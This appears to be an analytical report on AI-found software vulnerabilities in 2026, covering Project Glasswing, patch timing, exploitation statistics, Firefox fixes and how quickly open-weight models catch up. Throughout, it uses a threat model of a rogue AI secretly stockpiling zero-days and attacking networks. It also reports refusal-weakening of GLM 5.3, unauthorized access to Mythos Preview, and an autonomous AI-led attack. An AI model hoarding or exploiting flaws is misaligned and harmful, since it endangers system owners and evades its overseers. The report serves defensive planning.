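Microsoft's email and meeting services failed in 74 countries, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the failures to the rush to fix flaws found with AI. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind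 recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

Of the week's five cases, only the NSA's has an official explanation that involves security patches. Overworked staff may have made mistakes in the other four, as Observer's columnist suspects from work with technology executives, but nobody has shown this. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all five cases to AI-driven patching.

Installing a patch without testing it can cause an outage, and owners can compare that risk with the risk of waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 3% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and testing would prevent it. Testing then saves $30,000 on average. If each day of delay brings a 0.2% chance of a break-in that costs $5 million, waiting costs an average of $10,000 a day, and testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than three days. If the daily chance is 0.01%, waiting costs $500 a day, and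 the owner could test for up to 60 days. No single testing period would therefore suit every patch.

### Protection before the patch

Until they can install a patch, system owners can often make the flaw harder to reach. SC Media's commentary on the Drupal experiment suggests blocking outside access to the vulnerable part of a system, adding a narrow firewall rule that stops the attack, or switching off the affected feature. Staff should then try the known exploit to check that the block works, and confirm that legitimate users can still do their jobs.

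A company can save a lot of work by first identifying which machines need emergency action. Tuskira gives the example of a critical flaw in nginx, a program that serves websites, at a company running 1,200 copies. Once staff have excluded the copies that lack the vulnerable feature, that outsiders cannot reach or that a firewall already protects, only three need emergency action. This approach works against an attacker coming in from the internet, but a rogue AI already inside the company's network could reach many of the other 1,197 copies.

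Narrow workarounds also fail when a related flaw appears. Owners of Linux machines could block the Copy Fail flaw by turning off one kernel component. A week later, Dirty Frag gave attackers the same control through different components, so machines where owners had only turned off the first component were vulnerable again.

Broader measures can work against flaws that nobody has reported, including those in a rogue AI's stockpile. Owners can remove software they do not use, and developers can divide programs into compartments so that one flaw exposes less. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for both as moderate. In one set of tests, removing unneeded parts of an operating system's kernel eliminated 50% to 85% of the code exposed to attack. After Chrome began keeping websites in separate compartments, reports of bugs that let one site bypass its separation from another fell from nine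 to two in six months.

The usual advice for equipment that will never get a patch is to isolate it. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network and let it communicate only with the server that stores its images. Lbath and colleagues found government guidance recommending isolation but no measurement of how well it works, and nobody has tested any of these measures against an AI attacker. The scanner could still be attacked through the image server, so the hospital should patch that server first.

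## Whether AI-driven patching has reduced attacks so far

Software companies using AI have fixed far more flaws in 2026 than in earlier years, but nobody has yet measured a fall in the number that attackers exploit. Attackers exploit a smaller share of publicly disclosed flaws than before, mainly because many more are now disclosed.

### Before and after Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave some large American firms Mythos Preview months before other firms could get a comparable model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used the launch to measure the effect of access. It compared 13 firms, the twelve launch partners (counting Anthropic) and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. None of the Chinese firms could join the project because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models.

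His method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. If a Glasswing firm went from 30 published flaws a month to 90 while a Chinese firm went from 10 to 15, the first tripled and the second grew by half. The estimated effect of access would be 3 ÷ 1.5, or a doubling. Mosk estimated this for all the firms at once with the equation

log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × A + ε

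Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month, and A is 1 if the firm had access that month and 0 if it did not. α is the firm's usual level, δ is the effect of whatever affected all firms that month, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimated effect of access, β, is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they otherwise would have, or about 36 extra per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The number of published flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times.

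Several checks supported the result. Mosk found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, and leaving out any single firm changed the estimate only modestly. But the firms did not benefit equally. Microsoft's published flaws rose from about 100 per month before the launch to 592 per month from June to September, while the Linux Foundation's rose from 9 to 10.

The firms also seem to have found new flaws rather than cleared old reports. The number of flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing a backlog of old reports would have lengthened that time.

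Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the Glasswing firms' repair times did not increase relative to other vendors', and the margin of error rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors such as Debian and Ubuntu still took a median of one day to pass on a fix. Like the repair times discussed earlier, these figures exclude unfixed flaws.

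Researchers outside the firms changed where they searched. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but the increase suggests that a hoarder could lose flaws to these researchers even in software that Mythos Preview never scanned.

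### Which flaws attackers used

Mosk then dated the first known attack on each flaw, using lists kept by CISA and VulnCheck. Attacks on Chinese products take longer to come to light, so he added a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. He followed this group only until May 2026, because some of the firms may have joined Glasswing in June.

| Measure | Glasswing firms before access | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
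|---|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | 1.4% to 1.6% | Down 0.9 points | Down 0.6 points, possibly by chance |
| Share exploited within three months | 1.7% to 1.9% | Down 0.8 points, possibly by chance | Down 1.2 points |
| Share already exploited when published (zero-days) | 1.2% to 1.4% | Down 0.8 points | Down 0.9 points |
| Number exploited within three months | About 6.5 a month | Too few cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

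Relative to Chinese firms, the share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, and the zero-day share fell by about 70%. Mosk calls the decline only suggestive because just 13 firms had access and attacks are rare.

The share could fall this far even if AI prevented no attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If the firms publish 830 flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.8%, although customers face as many attacks as before.

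The zero-day share is even easier to dilute, because companies learn of many zero-days by catching someone using them, while flaws found by scanning usually haven't been caught in use. Adding scanned flaws to the total therefore almost always lowers the zero-day share. Mosk makes this point himself, and adds that if defenders were taking zero-days away from attackers, the number of zero-days should fall along with their share.

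That number did not clearly change, but the test was weak. It covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch, when the Glasswing firms had about four exploited zero-days a month. Mosk's margin of error allows for anything from a fall of nearly three quarters to a rise of more than four fifths. Before Mythos Preview existed, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months. The study therefore does not show whether AI has taken flaws away from attackers.

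The evidence so far gives some reassurance about Rescorla's worry that publishing flaws would lead to attacks on unpatched machines. A public system that predicts exploitation scored the extra flaws about as high as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Yet the number that attackers exploited within three months did not rise to match. Perhaps attackers have time for only a few flaws and choose the most profitable ones. If so, the protection may not last once AI does more of their work.

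### How good the comparison is

The great advantage of Chinese firms as a comparison group is that they could never get Mythos Preview. They also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. But they are much smaller than the Glasswing firms, and two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for a large share of the flaws in the group's products.

China's disclosure rules could also have distorted the results. If officials had started to withhold flaws in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. But Mosk found that Chinese vendors published about 62 flaws a month after the launch, up from 46, and that independent researchers received credit for more Chinese flaws than before. He cannot rule out that officials withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

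The comparison is weakest for attacks. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public, while for a Glasswing firm's product it typically appears the same day. Within three months, Mosk could count only eight exploited Chinese flaws, against 59 at the Glasswing firms, so a few more or fewer Chinese cases could noticeably change the result.

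The rise in disclosures is smaller in other comparisons. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, it was about 40% in the first two months, instead of 120% over six months. Some of the rise also began in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms could not use either. Allowing for that release reduces the effect of Mythos Preview to about 63%. AI very probably helped these firms find more flaws. It is uncertain how much Mythos Preview contributed, but anyone stockpiling those flaws would lose them whichever model found them.

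### Flaws missing from the public records

Mosk could count only published flaws. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, most of which were still unpublished. The extra disclosures Mosk measured come to about 470 a month across all 13 firms. At that pace, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, even if every extra disclosure were one of those flaws.

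Some of the missing flaws may already be fixed. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) notes that cloud companies often repair a flaw on their own servers without requesting a CVE record. Others may still be unpatched, and a rogue AI that knew of them could keep using them.

Mosk also could not see whether customers installed the fixes. According to Verizon figures cited by Lbath and colleagues, organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. A flaw can therefore count as fixed in Mosk's data while most affected machines still have it.

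### VulnCheck's and Google's counts

VulnCheck found known attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, or 1.3%. That is close to the usual rate. In Mosk's data, between 1.4% and 2.4% of all flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 had known attacks by October, depending on the group of firms. Many of the AI-found flaws are newer, so attackers have had less time to use them. The low figure therefore does not show that AI mostly finds harmless flaws, or that finding them prevented attacks.

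Attackers can also use the flaws that defenders find with AI once those flaws are public. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Google's threat researchers count exploited flaws across the industry. In their data, published flaws roughly doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attacks increased too.

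| Exploited flaws in Google's count | Monthly average, 2025 | Monthly average, January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | About 2.6 | About 6.6 |
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |

N-days grew much faster than zero-days. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public exploit code into attacks. The rise in zero-days came largely from August, when the count jumped to 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly above the 2025 level. A few busy attackers or one large theft of exploits could produce a month like August.

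Google's figures do not show that mass patching has already reduced attacks, nor do they show that it has failed, because attacks might have risen faster without it. Google found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026, a lower rate than VulnCheck's 1.3%. The two companies track attacks differently, so the gap between their rates does not show whether AI-found flaws are more dangerous than others.

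### What these figures can say about a hoard

Suppose a rogue AI holds 100 secret flaws and uses none of them. If defenders find and fix 60, the AI loses most of its stockpile, but the number of exploited zero-days stays at zero, just as it would if they fixed none.

When ITPro asked Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam why zero-day attacks had barely grown, he suggested that either AI was not yet good enough to find many important zero-days, or states and exploit brokers were finding large numbers of them and keeping them secret. He thought the second explanation less likely because so many honest researchers are searching too. But the first is hard to accept after what Mythos Preview found in browsers and operating systems. Honest researchers would also expose the secret flaws only if they found the same ones, and even then nobody would know that someone else had been holding them.

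A rising count of zero-day attacks can even mean that hoards are losing value. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a holder who expects to lose a flaw soon should use it sooner. The jump in August could have happened because several hoarders used their flaws before someone patched them, because attackers found more flaws with AI, or because defenders became better at spotting attacks.

Testing an AI on zero-days that attackers are known to have held would show whether defenders' tools find the kind of flaws that attackers keep, which counts of attacks cannot show. Researchers could take the zero-days discovered in a given month, give the AI the code from before the fixes, and count how many it finds. If it found 70 out of 100, defenders who had run it earlier could probably have removed most of them. The model must not have seen the fixes in its training data, and the test would not cover flaws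 that nobody has used.

### Firefox, the most favourable case

Firefox should be one of the easiest products to rid of security flaws, because Mozilla owns the code, employs a security team and can send updates straight to users. Early in 2026, Mozilla searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in Firefox 150, released in April, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes that month, counting flaws from all sources, compared with 31 in April 2025.

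Someone stockpiling vulnerabilities would have wanted some of the 271 flaws. The sample of reports in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) includes a 15-year-old flaw, a 20-year-old flaw that was one of several rated high-severity, and several that could help an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Buntz wrote that only three of the 271 received their own CVE records and that the rest were less serious, but the number of records is a poor guide to severity because Mozilla often groups flaws found by its own staff under a shared record.

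The second search came only a couple of months after the first and found twelve times as many flaws. Mozilla had improved both its methods and its model, and the first search had left many flaws in Firefox undiscovered.

A test by the research organisation Epoch AI, which produced the six Firefox attacks by GLM 5.3 mentioned earlier, later uncovered another serious flaw. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and puts the cost at about $1,000. The model used recent fixes that had not yet reached users, along with an unpublished flaw that let it escape the sealed compartment and that it found afresh in every attack. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

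Either Mozilla's large clean-up missed a flaw that was already in Firefox in April, or programmers added it later and the checks on new code missed it. An open-weight model found this zero-day in all six attempts, even though Firefox is one of the most thoroughly searched programs in the world. A rogue AI could have found it too, without disclosing it. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of spending, though a stronger model might succeed.

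Mozilla changed its release practice in response. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw from a patch has fewer clues to the next. Mozilla already keeps some of the tests that accompany a fix private until users have the update. These measures should make attacks on half-updated browsers harder, but they do nothing to stop someone who already has a complete set of flaws.

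In April, Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argued that attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find but machines could not. An attacker could spend months of expert work looking for one such flaw, while a defender had to find them all. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that human experts could discover but Mythos Preview could not, so it concluded that defenders could now search the whole program cheaply.

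Mozilla's argument is a good one about human attackers. Against a rogue AI, the gap that matters is between the defenders' model and the rogue's, and it can reopen whenever the rogue's is better. Mozilla's case would be stronger if repeated searches with better models found fewer and fewer old flaws, but so far the better model has found more.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A head start helps defenders only if they install fixes before attackers get equally good models. Researchers have measured in several ways how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

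| What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|
| Launch of Mythos Preview and launch of GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 and of GLM-5.2, which has similar cyber abilities | About 4 months |
| Chinese open-weight models and American models, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| Closed and open-weight models' scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10 |
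| First documented expert-level discovery on real software | Almost 14 months |

The second row comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last two come from Lbath and colleagues, who treat the 14 months as an upper limit because people can use a model for some time before anyone documents it. Defenders deciding how fast to patch are safer relying on the shorter estimates.

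The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them closed quickly in the summer. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in June and Mythos Preview scored 57.2, according to figures that Mosk collected. Two months later Z.ai, the Chinese company behind both GLM models, reported a score of 54.4 for GLM 5.3, according to Baptista and Chen at Reuters. The open-weight GLM 5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, but not with its successor, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0. Z.ai had specifically trained GLM 5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

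Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM 5.3. Besides the browser exploits described earlier, its researchers used the model to find previously unknown flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working browser exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's time and eight hours of the model's, and cost $20.40 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). After the researchers altered the model's parameters to weaken its refusals, it could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open weights, but CAISI's and Epoch AI's results are consistent with its findings.

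Some critics think that defenders never had much of a head start. The security company Aisle gave small open-weight models just the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised with Mythos Preview, and the models recognised much of what was wrong. Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code therefore does not require a frontier model. But Aisle had already done the hardest part of the search by picking those pieces out of huge programs, and a model that also flags sound code would be of little use for searching a whole program. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, and concluded from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

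In June Aisle said its own system, which combines models with other software, had beaten Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs independent testing. If the claim is true, a well-designed search program can make up for a weaker model, and attackers can build such programs too.

Defenders may also have lost some of their head start. In April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers, partly by guessing where the model was hosted. They said they only wanted to play with it. When Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* described the report, Anthropic was investigating and nobody had confirmed it. A leak like this would eliminate the lag for whoever got in.

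Attackers have begun running their own AI models. In November Google described an exposed server on which several AI agents, using local models, compared software before and after security patches, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google called this the first attack it had observed in which AI found and exploited flaws without human help. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Because the system worked largely from patches, it is better evidence of a threat to people who are slow to update than of a stockpile of zero-days.

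### Whether fixes arrive in time

GLM 5.3 launched 129 days after Mythos Preview. A defender who finds a flaw on day 100 of that head start has 29 days left to repair it and install the fix. The last useful day for finding a flaw is therefore the length of the head start minus the time needed for repair and installation.

The table applies this to the delays measured in the two previous sections. It allows five days to confirm and report each flaw, then 20 days for browser makers to fix it or 108 days for other vendors, the middle of the range for the Zero Day Initiative. For installation, it uses the two weeks from the browser example and Microsoft's figures for other equipment.

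| Software or equipment | Days from discovery to a typical installed fix | Last useful day with a 129-day head start | Last useful day with an 8-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 39 | 90 | 204 |
| Program on a Windows workstation | 127 | 2 | 116 |
| Program on a Linux server | About 183 | Too late from the start | 60 |
| Slow network appliance | About 478 | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |

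With a four-month lead, browser makers have three months to search for vulnerabilities, while makers of ordinary office software would have to find almost all of them in the first two days. For network appliances that are slow to be patched, even an eight-month lead is too short. These are typical times, so many machines would get the fix later, though companies that rush a serious fix can be faster. The table also leaves out attackers who work from a published patch, and the lead over them ends sooner.

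Open-source projects have already missed the shorter deadline for many flaws. At least 61% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch on 2 November, eleven weeks after GLM 5.3 was released. An attacker could have used that model to search for them.

Attackers who get an equally good model still have to choose programs, pay for the search and build exploits, so defenders have some time to keep patching after their head start ends. Defenders also get a new head start with each better restricted model. But each new model may find flaws that the previous one missed, and those also need repair within a few months. Old equipment that takes more than a year to update could still lack fixes for flaws found by one generation of models when attackers get the next.
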